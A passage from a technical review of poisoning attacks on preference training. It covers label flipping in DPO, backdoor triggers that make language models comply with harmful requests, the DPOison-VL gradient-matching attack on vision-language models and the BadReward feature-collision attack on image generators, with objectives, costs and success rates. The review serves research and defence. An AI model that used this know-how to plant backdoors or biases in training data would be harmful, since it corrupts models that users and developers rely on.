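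A high weight doesn't guarantee success, though. As with random flips, the right answer stays ahead as long as honest pairs of the same kind are the majority. A trigger avoids most of this conflict because honest pairs don't contain it, so the model can fit both sets of pairs by treating prompts with the trigger differently. This is probably why Pathmanathan and colleagues found that random swaps with a trigger worked better than chosen swaps without one.

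### The fewest flips an attacker needs

Two papers presented at conferences in 2026 ask how few labels an attacker could flip to get a chosen result. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse a simplified form of DPO in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. Flipping pair i then shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed vector vᵢ, whose length is at most 2β. The attacker picks the weights that the model should end up with. If g is the gradient of the unpoisoned loss at those weights, training will settle there only if the flips cancel it:

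Σ vᵢ = −g

The sum covers the flipped pairs. Since each can contribute a length of at most 2β, the number of flips k must satisfy

k ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

With β = 0.1 and ‖g‖ = 10, for example, the attacker needs at least 50 flips. A smaller β weakens each flip, but it also tends to shrink g, so lowering β is not a defence in itself. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, a lower β made models easier to poison.

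This minimum assumes that all the flips push in the same direction. Let B be the length of the longest vᵢ, and μ the largest cosine similarity between any two of them, ignoring its sign. Yang and colleagues prove that no set of k flips can succeed exactly if

‖g‖² > B²[k + μk(k − 1)]

Suppose g is ten times as long as the longest vᵢ. If all the vectors are perpendicular, μ is 0 and the attacker needs at least 100 flips. If some of them point in the same direction, μ is 1 and the formula rules out only attacks with fewer than 10 flips. A dataset with many similar comparisons may therefore be easier to attack.

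Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, but Yang and colleagues describe two methods that can find small sets in favourable cases. Their tests on real comparisons were tiny, with 7 flips among 50 pairs and 10 among 401. Because they chose the flips first and derived the target from them, the tests show that the methods can recover a small attack but don't show how small a useful attack could be.

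Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start from an existing attack and look for fewer flips with the same effect. Their reward model assigns a weight to each of n fixed features. Two sets of flips have the same effect if they change the label-weighted total of each feature difference by the same amount. This condition gives only n equations, so many sets are equivalent when there are many more comparisons than features. Standard optimization software can find the one with the fewest flips, although rounding the result to whole flips makes it approximate.

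They applied this method to an attack that flips 5% of labels to make answers longer, then trained whole models with DPO. With about 74,000 comparisons, the method needed 8% to 13% fewer flips. With about 161,000, it needed 20% to 30% fewer, which at best cut the share of flipped labels from 5% to 3.5%, but the answers also lengthened less than under the original attack. With 3,820, it did not reduce the number of flips, because the models had more features than there were comparisons. In tests on synthetic data, the method began to reduce the number of flips once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. SPA-VL has 23 times as many comparisons as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has features, so its size might help an attacker who could flip its labels.

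### Share or number

A larger dataset is harder to poison if an attack must corrupt a certain share of the data, but collecting more clean data gives little protection if the attack needs only a fixed number of examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents in which a trigger came before gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents. With 250, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

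The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. This held even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 161 training runs meant to plant a hidden behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. These results agree with Carlini and Terzis's finding that 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well in CLIP datasets of very different sizes.

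A theoretical paper, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), offers a possible explanation. In its simple model, a network that can learn new features develops a detector for the trigger. If the poisoned share of the data falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger has to be only 10 times stronger to compensate, compared with 100 times in a network with fixed features. The poisoned share can matter in practice too. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) found that doubling the clean data stopped an attack when each training step used the whole dataset, but not when each step used a small random batch, as is usual.

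There are several reasons to doubt that the figure of 250 applies to preference pairs. Each of Souly and colleagues' documents gave the model hundreds of gibberish tokens to imitate, whereas a preference pair teaches only through the difference between two answers. Their attack also had to teach only a simple reaction to a trigger. An attack without a trigger has to overcome honest pairs about the same subject, so its success should depend on its share of those pairs. With PPO, the attacker doesn't write the answers the policy is trained on. Souly and colleagues did not test poisoning during preference training or whether their backdoors would survive it. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

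The evidence from preference data is mixed on whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the dataset matters more. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of pairs an attacker must add is proportional to the dataset's size. Rando and Tramèr also concluded that share matters more, because two passes with 3% poison worked less well than one pass with 5%. This is weak evidence, because a second pass repeats the same prompts and they never varied the amount of clean data. Baumgärtner and colleagues' results point slightly the other way, since 2,000 and 3,500 pairs had similar effects in datasets that differed eightfold in size. In SPA-VL, 5% would be about 4,700 pairs, while the 2,100 pairs that Rando and Tramèr needed would be 2.3%.

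### Text and image triggers in vision-language models

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) provides figures for models that take images, but it tested supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates one answer, rather than preference training. It added about 200 poisoned examples to 20,000 clean ones, or 1%, and trained two VLMs of about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

Trigger words in the question succeeded at least 97% of the time in making the models refuse, add a fixed sentence, comply with a harmful request, or answer as if the picture were the Mona Lisa. Making the models say "banana" in place of "car" was harder, with success rates from 18% to 78%.

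Image triggers varied widely in how often they worked. A small patch of noise never made LLaVA refuse, but a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image did so 97.3% of the time. The same picture made Qwen refuse 64.3% of the time. When 5% of the data was poisoned, however, the patch of noise made LLaVA refuse 99.3% of the time.

When the poisoned examples contained both a trigger word and an image trigger, the models learned mainly the word. For refusals, the word alone worked almost every time and the image trigger alone never did. This is a disadvantage for an image publisher, who can't add a word to the question. The team kept the vision encoder frozen in these tests, and the results might differ in a pipeline that trains it.

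### Losses designed for noisy labels

Some versions of DPO allow for mistaken labels. The developer estimates the probability ε that a label is wrong and builds it into the loss. Write L(m) for the ordinary DPO loss at margin m, so that L(−m) is the loss for the same pair with its answers swapped. Conservative DPO uses a weighted average:

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m)

This stops the model from becoming too sure of any one label. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

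[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

If every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, the errors cancel on average, so the expected gradient equals the gradient from clean labels. Differentiating the losses gives the following weights for β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1.

| Loss | Pair at margin +20 | Pair at margin −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.012 | 0.088 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.002 | 0.078 |
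| Robust DPO | 0.024 | 0.101 |

Neither loss removes a contradictory pair's influence on the model. Robust DPO even increases it, and relies on a larger increase in the influence of honest pairs to compensate. That works for random errors, because every subject has about nine honest pairs for each false one. But an attacker can put all the false labels on prompts that contain a trigger. The error rate on those prompts is then 100%, so there are no honest pairs to compensate.

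Estimating ε more accurately wouldn't solve this. If 0.5% of the labels are false, the correct overall ε is 0.005, which makes both losses almost identical to ordinary DPO. Yet in Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests, corrupting that share of the labels made a model noticeably more harmful when the attacker chose the pairs, and had almost no effect when the pairs were chosen at random.

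## DPOison-VL: correct preference pairs with altered images

Losses that allow for false labels can't help against DPOison-VL, an attack Jian and Yang published in October 2026, because all its labels are correct. The attacker adds pairs like the earlier one about a blue car, in which "blue" is rightly preferred to "red", and alters only the image's pixels, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. After training on a few hundred such pairs, a VLM calls most red cars blue.

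The attack needs no trigger, so an ordinary photograph of a red car can produce the false answer. Jian and Yang also used altered photographs of Joe Biden to make models misidentify Donald Trump as Biden, and altered photographs of green traffic lights to make them report red lights as green. The altered pictures always show the subject that the model will wrongly name, so someone who suspected an attack on the recognition of Trump would not find it by inspecting every picture of Trump in the training data.

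### A two-level objective

The attacker works with two groups of photographs. Those of blue cars go into the poisoned pairs. Those of red cars stay unaltered and never enter the training data, because the attacker uses them only to measure how close the model is to making the mistake. For each red car, let s(y) be the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that a model with parameters θ assigns to answer y. Over M red cars, the correct answer's average lead is

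T(θ) = (1/M) Σ [s(correct answer) − s(attacker's answer)]

Averaging per token stops a long answer from scoring badly just because it is long. If the correct answer averages −0.5 and the false one −2.0, the lead is 1.5. A negative T means the model tends to favour "blue" for red cars.

The attacker wants T to be as low as possible after the victim's training. If δ stands for all the pixel changes, the objective is

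minimise T(θ*(δ)) over δ, with no change larger than 8/255,

where θ*(δ) is the θ that minimises Σ L(z; θ) over all clean and poisoned pairs z

The lower level is ordinary DPO training with the loss L given earlier. The victim runs this training, and the attacker can influence it only through the images. Solving the problem exactly would mean tracing the effect of every pixel through the whole training run, again after each small change to the images. That would take too much memory and computing time for a modern VLM.

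### One step in place of the whole run

Jian and Yang therefore replace the training run with its first step. Let g_c and g_p be the gradients of the DPO loss on a batch of clean pairs and a batch of poisoned ones, and let η be the step size. After one step the parameters are

θ′ = θ₀ − η(g_c + g_p)

If g_t is the gradient of T, the lead after this step is approximately

T(θ′) ≈ T(θ₀) − η(g_t · g_c) − η(g_t · g_p)

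The attacker can change only the last term. That term lowers the lead when g_t and g_p point in similar directions, meaning the step that improves the fit to the poisoned pairs also makes the model more likely to call red cars blue. The attacker therefore adjusts the pixels to maximise cos(g_t, g_p), the cosine similarity of the two gradients.

A pair with an unaltered image of a blue car has almost no such side effect. Altering the image changes how the model processes it, and therefore which parameters training adjusts to favour "blue" over "red".

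This technique is called gradient matching. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as an attack on image classifiers. They altered 0.05% of the training pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone. 80% of the time, a classifier newly trained on this data mislabeled a photograph they had chosen in advance. They matched only the directions of the gradients because the lengths vary greatly during training. They proved that if the directions stay aligned and the steps are small enough, the victim's ordinary training also reduces the attacker's loss. An attacker can align the gradients at only one set of parameters, but in their test the alignment stayed positive throughout training.

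Jian and Yang start from random pixel changes and improve them over 200 rounds. In each round, they calculate how changing each colour value would affect the cosine similarity, then move the value by up to half a unit out of 255 in the helpful direction. A penalty discourages large changes. The main experiments took about 600 hours on H100 graphics cards, which many small groups could afford.

### Choosing which pairs to add

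For each task, the team made between 1,090 and 1,195 candidate pairs from fewer than 280 photographs and added only the best ones. The score of a pair z measures how much a training step on it would lower T:

ψ(z) = −λ(g_t · b)

Here b is the bracketed term in the DPO gradient, the direction that favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, and λ is the pair's weight. All pairs start with the same weight, so the ranking depends only on g_t · b. Unlike the cosine, this product also depends on the length of the gradient, so if two pairs have gradients in equally useful directions, the pair with the longer gradient gets the higher score.

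In a check on the car task, the scores closely predicted how one real training step changed the lead. The highest-scoring pairs reduced the lead most, but the lowest-scoring pairs increased it, so 200 rounds of alteration had not made every picture useful to the attacker.

The scores also give a condition for success. Let ρ be the number of poisoned pairs divided by the number of clean ones, and let ψ_p and ψ_c be the two groups' average scores. For a threshold κ that lies between ψ_c and ψ_p, and depends on the starting lead and on the number and size of the training steps, T is certain to end below zero if

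ρ > (κ − ψ_c) / (ψ_p − κ)

If the clean pairs have no average effect on the lead (ψ_c = 0), the poisoned pairs' average score must be more than 51 times the threshold for a ρ of 2% to meet the condition. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, a more complicated standard method.

For a fixed number of steps, this formula depends on the poison's share of the data, not on the number of poisoned pairs. Jian and Yang never varied the amount of clean data, so their results don't show which of the two matters in practice.

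### Results on four models

The clean data consisted of 12,283 pairs about 5,392 images: 7,111 pairs concerned yes-or-no questions about objects, and 5,172 were pairs of descriptions. To make the description pairs, the starting VLM wrote five descriptions of each image, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The description pairs therefore came from an automatic pipeline, but the attacker's pairs did not pass through it. A poisoning rate of 2% meant adding 246 poisoned pairs, and 5% meant adding 614.

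The team attacked four models: Qwen3-VL with about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, and InternVL3.5 with about 1 billion and 8 billion. Training made two passes over the data and used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. For each task, the team tested the model on 200 new photographs of the target (such as red cars) and 200 of the base subject (such as blue cars). The table gives the smaller Qwen model's results in percent.

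| | Trump as Biden | Red car as blue | Red light as green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| **Attack success rate** | | | |
| DPOison-VL | 79.8 | 66.5 | 98.0 |
| Unaltered images | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Random alterations | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Crafted alterations, pairs picked at random | 74.2 | 59.5 | 91.8 |
| Unaltered target images, answers swapped | 83.8 | 64.0 | 98.5 |
| **Accuracy on the base subject** | | | |
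| DPOison-VL | 86.0 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| Unaltered images | 88.5 | 90.0 | 90.2 |

The researchers used a language model, GPT-6-luna, to classify which answers counted as successes, and their own ratings gave figures within 2.5 percentage points of the model's. They also used GPT-6-luna, rather than human inspectors, to check that the altered images still showed the same things.

Accuracy on blue cars and green lights rose, but a model that had become more likely to answer "blue" or "green" would also do well on those pictures. Two general tests provide some evidence against broad damage. With the traffic-light poison at 2%, the score on VizWiz, which uses questions from blind people, fell from 37.9 to 37.8, and the score on GQA, which uses questions about everyday scenes, fell from 57.6 to 56.9. Neither test specifically measures accuracy on cars of other colours.

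The larger Qwen model was more vulnerable than the smaller one on car colour, where 86.0% of attacks on it succeeded at a 5% poisoning rate, but less vulnerable on traffic lights. Another task aimed to make models describe junk food as healthy. At a 2% poisoning rate, this attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on the smaller Qwen model, 87.0% on the larger one and 48.5% on the larger InternVL model.

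Further training did not remove the effect. With 8% poison, success on identity and traffic lights stayed high through five passes, while success on car colour peaked after two passes and then declined moderately.

The low rates may make the attack look more efficient than it would be on other datasets. The clean data contained descriptions and questions about whether objects were present, so few, if any, clean pairs were about a car's colour or a person's identity. The attacker's pairs probably made up nearly all the training data on those questions. A dataset with thousands of clean pairs about red cars would counteract the attack more strongly.

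### What the controls rule out

Unaltered and randomly altered images produced almost no errors, so the pairs themselves are not the cause. The choice of pairs also explains little, since picking altered pairs at random instead of by score reduced the attack's success by only 5.6 to 7 points.

Selection can matter much more in other settings. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to steer a text model with unaltered preference pairs. The method scores each pair by how much more a model favours the chosen answer when instructed to show a trait such as sycophancy. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait, but DPO training on them increases it, even in a different model. Someone who only curates a dataset could therefore influence what a model learns from it.

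The most striking comparison is with swapped answers, a control for which Jian and Yang cite Kusaka and colleagues. The attacker takes unaltered photographs of red cars and marks "blue" as the better answer. Altering only the images was about as effective and avoided this visible error. Jian and Yang emphasise that DPOison-VL did better on car colour, but its 2.5-point lead is only about five photographs out of 200. Choosing more carefully which answers to swap, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did for text models, might also have strengthened the control.

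Gradient matching also seems necessary. A simpler alteration, which makes the vision encoder's output for one picture resemble its output for another, succeeded at most 12.5% of the time.

### Models the attacker did not prepare for

All these results are for an attacker who has the weights of the model that the victim will train. To test an attacker without those weights, Jian and Yang altered the pictures using the smaller Qwen model and trained the other three models on them. The table shows how many percentage points the alterations added to the success rate, compared with training on the same pairs with unaltered pictures.

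| Victim | Trump as Biden | Red car as blue | Red light as green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.0 | 14.5 | 42.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.0 | 18.5 | 41.0 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 58.5 |

Without the alterations, no success rate exceeded 0.5%, so the effect carries over to other models, though it is much weaker. The larger Qwen model called 15% of red cars blue, compared with 86% when the attacker used that model's own weights, although the two tests may not have used the same number of pairs. The larger InternVL model usually refuses to identify people. After poisoning, it named Biden in 12.5% of photographs of Trump and 12.0% of photographs of Biden.

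An attacker might improve transfer by making the alterations with several models at once. When Geiping and colleagues did this with classifiers, the attack's success rate on the architecture least like the original one rose from 8% to 35%. Nobody seems to have tried it with VLMs and DPO.

### Cropping, resizing and compression

Developers often crop, resize or compress images before training, which could disrupt small pixel changes. Jian and Yang randomly cropped or resized each poisoned image and retrained the smaller Qwen model. The identity attack still succeeded about 90% of the time at a poisoning rate of 3%, and the traffic-light attack succeeded about as often at 4%.

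JPEG compression had a more uneven effect. The identity attack remained strong at moderate poisoning rates, and the traffic-light attack worked but needed more poison. The car-colour attack had limited success even at the highest rates tested, up to 8%. Filters that look for unusual image embeddings did little or no better than removing images at random.

These attacks were not designed to survive such processing, and other studies suggest that designing for it makes attacks much more effective. Geiping and colleagues found that random cropping and flipping during the victim's training cut their attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When they applied similar changes while making the poison, the rate rose to 91.25%.

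The same pattern appears in supervised fine-tuning of VLMs. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao et al., 2024), the source of the Biden and Trump photographs, added altered pictures with correct descriptions to 3,500 clean examples. Fifty altered pictures were enough to make LLaVA-1.5 identify Trump as Biden more than 95% of the time. The attack survived JPEG compression in three of four tasks, and taking compression into account when making the alterations improved most of the results. *DP^2-VL* (Miao, Jia et al., 2026) used a related method to protect private photographs from being used to train VLMs. It applied random blurring, noise, cropping and resizing while making the alterations, and reports that the protection withstands a range of such operations.

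Harsher processing can give more protection. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested several methods against gradient matching on a small image classifier. Without these methods, the attack succeeded 90% of the time. Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, reduced this to 45%, or 72% when the attacker prepared for it. Another method blanks out random patches in several copies of each picture and trains on the copy that the model handles worst. It reduced the success rate to 5%, or 20% when the attacker prepared for it, but also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 86%.

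Mixup has no obvious equivalent for preference pairs, because there is no simple way to blend two written answers. DPO could train on the hardest of several patched copies of an image, but this would take more computation, and the patches might cover the object in question. No one appears to have tested this with DPO.

### If the pipeline wrote its own answers

In DPOison-VL, Jian and Yang collected the answers before altering the pictures, so the answers did not depend on the alterations. The starting VLM generated 16 answers for each unaltered photograph, and Jian and Yang kept those that clearly named one person or colour. They took the chosen answers from the photographs of blue cars and the rejected ones from the photographs of red cars.

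*DPOison-VL* cites a dataset with several sources, which Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe in *VLFeedback*, to show that outsiders might be able to contribute pairs. But those sources supplied images and questions, not finished pairs. At least four models from a pool of 12 answered each question, and GPT-4V scored the answers. Someone who had altered a picture in a source dataset would not have controlled the answers or the preference.

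Suppose such a pipeline received one of the altered blue cars. The outcomes below follow from the DPO gradient, but the paper tests none of them.

| Answers to the altered picture | Judge's choice | Likely effect on red cars |
|---|---|---|
| All say "blue" | Depends on other details | Little or none |
| Some say "blue", some "red" | "Blue" | Similar to DPOison-VL |
| Some say "blue", some "red" | "Red" | Opposite to DPOison-VL |

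Competent answer-writing models will probably all call the car blue, so training would have no contrast between "blue" and "red" to learn from. Weak models make mistakes. In the VLFeedback pool, GPT-4V's average rating for faithfulness to the image, on a scale from 1 to 5, ranged from 1.52 for the worst model to 4.60 for GPT-4V itself. But the attacker needs a model to make one particular mistake about a particular picture.

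The attack would be most likely to work if the alteration misled some of the models that write answers but not the judge. A misled judge would swap the chosen and rejected answers, which would reverse the sign of b and therefore of the pair's score. The first training step would then push the model towards calling red cars red, the opposite of what the attacker wants. An attacker would therefore have to decide in advance whether to target the judge or the training gradient.

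Some automatic methods create the right contrast without any mistake. Liu and colleagues' method uses a good answer about a similar image as the rejected answer. If it matched an altered image of a blue car with an image of a red one, it would produce almost the same kind of pair as Jian and Yang did. Wadhawan and colleagues had GPT-4o edit an error into a correct answer, which could change "blue" to "red" or to some other colour. The effect is probably most likely to survive in these pipelines.

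Even then, the wording would differ from what the attacker expected, and the gradient the attacker matched depends on every word of both answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) also reports that the results of DPO depend largely on whether the answers resemble what the starting model would write, so answers from a pool of other models might weaken both the attack and the intended training. An attacker could try to find image alterations that work for many plausible answers, as others have done for many possible crops.

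Research on classifiers offers some evidence that an attacker can succeed without setting the labels. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) studied training in which the model labels most of the pictures itself. Adding a single misleading picture failed because the model labelled it correctly, but adding a series of pictures that gradually blended one image into another succeeded with only 0.1% of the unlabelled data. The model labelled the first picture correctly, then gave each similar picture the same label until it mislabelled the target. The attack depends on the model revising its labels during training. SPA-VL and VLFeedback used fixed models that wrote each answer before training began, so the error could not spread this way. It might spread if a developer repeatedly trained a model and then used it to write the answers for the next round.

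*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes another way to get a false answer into preference data for text models. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives the false one a good rating. An image publisher can't use this method because they control neither the question nor the rating.

A publisher also has to alter the pictures before knowing which model the victim will train. The pictures in SPA-VL had to be online by mid-2024, more than a year before Qwen3-VL came out, so nobody could have used that model's weights to alter them. The transfer results are therefore a better guide to a publisher's chances than the 98% success rate, though even they depend on the assumption that the attacker wrote the answers.

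Jian and Yang already had most of what they needed for a direct test. They could have run the altered photographs, with the question about the car's colour, through the automatic process that made their description pairs. This would have shown how often the process produced a pair that contrasted "blue" with "red". Training on the results would then have shown whether they still changed the model's answers.

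## BadReward: poisoned image pairs in the training of image generators

BadReward, an attack by Duan and colleagues, poisons preference data in which each pair consists of two images for the same prompt. Because the model being trained generates images, the altered picture can be the preferred answer, whereas in Jian and Yang's attack it is part of the question. The trigger is an ordinary phrase. For example, when asked for a CEO, a generator trained on the poisoned pairs usually draws a bald one.

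Preference training has recently become common for image generators. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 generators released after mid-2023 and found no reported use before May 2025. All five with public technical reports since August 2025 use it. Preference training comes late in training, so it can weaken earlier poison. The team poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that it drew Donald Trump when asked for a joker, and clean preference training then gradually reduced the effect. An attacker who poisons the preference data itself avoids this problem.

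### Feature collision

BadReward uses feature collision, the method Shafahi and colleagues used to alter the dog image. The target image shows the concept the attacker wants. BadReward replaces the penalty in the earlier formula with a fixed limit of 8 out of 255 on the change to each colour value.

Xu and colleagues had already used this method on VLMs in Shadowcast, their attack on supervised fine-tuning. They altered photographs of Joe Biden until a VLM's vision encoder produced vectors typical of photographs of Donald Trump. LLaVA-1.5 described each photograph, and GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the description to name Biden. Training adjusted only the language model, not the encoder, and taught it to associate these vectors with Biden. Because unaltered photographs of Trump produce similar vectors, the model learned to identify him as Biden.

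Altering each picture took about 86 seconds on one graphics card. With 50 altered pictures, the same method made LLaVA-1.5 mistake a check-engine light for a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. It could also distort the model's judgements, making it describe junk food as healthy.

The frozen encoder helps the attacker because training can't undo the collision. When Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer of a classifier, changes in the early layers moved the altered picture's vector back among those of its own class, and an attack with a single poisoned picture failed. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, accordingly considers feature collision well suited to cases where a developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model on a smaller dataset, for instance by training only the last layer. The attacker also needs to know which encoder the developer will use. *Transferable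 Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out that two images close together in one encoder's space may be far apart in another's. Shadowcast was generally weaker when Xu and colleagues used one VLM to make the pictures and attacked a different one.

### How the attacker builds a pair

Suppose the prompt asks for a CEO at a desk. The attacker generates three images:

- a good picture of a CEO with hair (the base)
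- a picture of a bald CEO (the target)
- a worse picture of a CEO with hair

In BadReward, the attacker alters a good picture so that the encoder represents it almost identically to a picture of a bald CEO, then submits it for annotation alongside a worse picture of a CEO with hair. Annotators choose the altered picture because it looks better, but in the encoder's space their choice is recorded as a preference for a bald CEO over one with hair.

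The encoder is usually the frozen CLIP, or the similar BLIP, inside the reward model. With DPO, it is usually the generator's own image encoder. Generators like Stable Diffusion learn to produce compressed vectors, which a decoder turns into pixels, so DPO training also receives only the encoder's output for the preferred picture.

Duan and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the attack, in which someone who contributes image pairs can openly submit the picture of the bald CEO and mark it as chosen.

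### Why reinforcement learning can amplify a small bias

The clean data consisted of 44,900 human comparisons from Rapidata, a crowdsourcing company. Duan and colleagues set the poisoning rate at 2%, or about 900 pairs, and trained two reward models: a CLIP-based model and ImageReward, which is built on BLIP. They tested how often each model scored a picture with the attacker's concept above one without it. Poisoning raised the CLIP-based model's rate from 49.2% to 95.3% for bald CEOs and from 25.8% to 97.6% for traffic accidents with blood.

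The next step was to train a generator against the reward model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The generator makes several images for the same prompt, and the reward model gives each one a score rᵢ. Training then makes an image more or less likely according to its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a group of four equally good images includes one of a bald CEO, which the poisoned reward model scores higher by a small amount δ. The mean is δ/4 above the other three scores, and the standard deviation is √3δ/4. That image's advantage is √3, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. Since δ cancels out, a tiny bias affects the generator's training as much as a large one. In practice, images also differ in quality, which increases the standard deviation and weakens the effect.

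The generator then makes new images, and more of them show bald CEOs. The reward model stays fixed, so it gives those images the same bonus again. The bonus stops pushing the generator toward bald CEOs only in groups where every image shows one or none does.

DPO has no such loop to amplify a slight bias, because it trains on a fixed set of pairs and never scores the generator's new images. The generator has to learn the concept directly from the poisoned pairs.

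The amplification can happen without an attacker. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often give similar images almost identical scores, and that dividing by their small standard deviation exaggerates the differences. Training with one reward model produced oversaturated images, and with another, unnaturally dark ones, even as the scores kept rising. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a similar problem with text, where removing the division improved quality and variety.

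For image generators, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests adjusting the standard deviation term to reduce this risk. Wang, Li and colleagues instead replace each score with the share of pairwise comparisons that an image wins. Both changes target accidental errors, and win rates may do little against a planted bias. In the example above, the image of the bald CEO would win all three of its comparisons even if its score were only slightly higher than the others.

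### Results on six goals

Duan and colleagues attacked two generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, under both training methods. Three VLMs judged by majority vote whether each generated image showed the concept. The table gives the percentage of images that did.

| Trigger | Concept | SDXL, clean | SDXL, DPO | SDXL, GRPO | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, DPO | SD 3.5, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
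| "traffic accident" | Blood | 3.1 | 51.6 | 60.9 | 4.7 | 40.6 | 92.6 |
| "attractive lady" | Black skin | 2.3 | 87.5 | 52.4 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 67.6 |
| "CEO" | Bald | 4.8 | 53.9 | 62.5 | 9.4 | 92.2 | 64.8 |
| "fruit" | Strawberry | 9.4 | 78.9 | 85.9 | 6.3 | 96.9 | 89.8 |
| "cat" | Anime style | 3.9 | 82.8 | 53.1 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 2.0 |
| "old" | Eyeglasses | 26.6 | 96.9 | 84.4 | 7.8 | 92.2 | 87.5 |

The highest rate was 96.88%, for strawberries on one generator and eyeglasses on the other. The attack accounts for only part of the eyeglasses figure, because the clean SDXL model already drew eyeglasses in over a quarter of its pictures of old people. On ordinary prompts, standard scores for image appeal and prompt match changed by less than 1%, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

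GRPO gave a higher rate than DPO in only four of the 12 comparisons. Amplification may explain how a reward model's bias can come to dominate a generator's output, but it doesn't make reinforcement learning the more vulnerable method overall.

The evidence for amplification is also indirect. Poisoning moved the reward models' scores less for eyeglasses than for black skin, yet the generators trained with GRPO drew eyeglasses more often, as one would expect if the size of the bias matters little. But the clean models also drew eyeglasses more often than black skin. A better test would vary the size of the bias and retrain the generator each time. Duan and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 2.5%, but measured its effect only on a reward model.

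They also compared BadReward with two attacks on supervised fine-tuning, Nightshade and B². With the better training method for each goal and generator, BadReward beat the stronger of the two attacks in seven of 12 cases and tied in one. Under GRPO, its effect built up more gradually than that of the supervised attacks, which had raised the rate for every goal after 128 of the 768 poisoned examples.

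### The failure on anime-style cats

The attack failed to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in anime style. The reward models had learned to prefer that style, choosing the anime cat about 90% of the time, so the failure came after the reward models were trained.

Duan and colleagues think the generator rarely or never produced an anime-style cat that the reward model could score highly. The clean version drew none in 256 attempts, and it drew realistic cats even when prompted for flat anime style. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs. Black skin, by contrast, appeared in 1.56% of images, so about 6% of this experiment's four-image groups would include it. That was enough for GRPO to raise the rate from 1.56% to 67.6%.

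It is plausible that GRPO failed for lack of examples to reward, but a count of zero in 256 doesn't establish this, because the true rate could still be about 1%, not far below 1.56%. The supervised attacks reached 52% and 63% on the same goal, so the generator could learn the style from suitable training examples, which fits this explanation. DPO's result of only 15.6% is harder to explain, since DPO supplies its own examples. The team suggests that DPO, too, can't move a generator far beyond what it already tends to produce.

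This limits attacks that work through the reward model. An attacker can check in advance whether a public generator ever produces the concept, but can't check this for a private one.

### What people saw in the altered images

BadReward depends on annotators choosing the altered picture without noticing anything wrong. In a blind study, three people judged each of 120 pairs, 20 for each goal. The majority preferred the altered picture in 91.67% of pairs and flagged only one pair as anomalous. When the preferred picture openly showed the concept, as in the version for pair contributors, the majority chose it in 70.83% of pairs.

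The 91.67% figure is mostly due to the attacker's choice of a poor picture as the alternative. The low number of flags is better evidence that the alterations were hard to see. However, the study was small, and individual annotators flagged up to 7.5% of the altered pictures.

If the remaining 8.33% of pairs entered the dataset with the preference reversed, they would cancel part of the attack. The formula for random flips given earlier implies that the average pull at the start of DPO would fall by a sixth, so an attacker could compensate with about 20% more pairs. Checks on the annotators wouldn't detect the attack, because the annotators answer honestly. Getting some 900 pairs into the annotation queue may be harder. Duan and colleagues assume the attacker can do this and did not test it on a real platform.

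### Filters on the finished images

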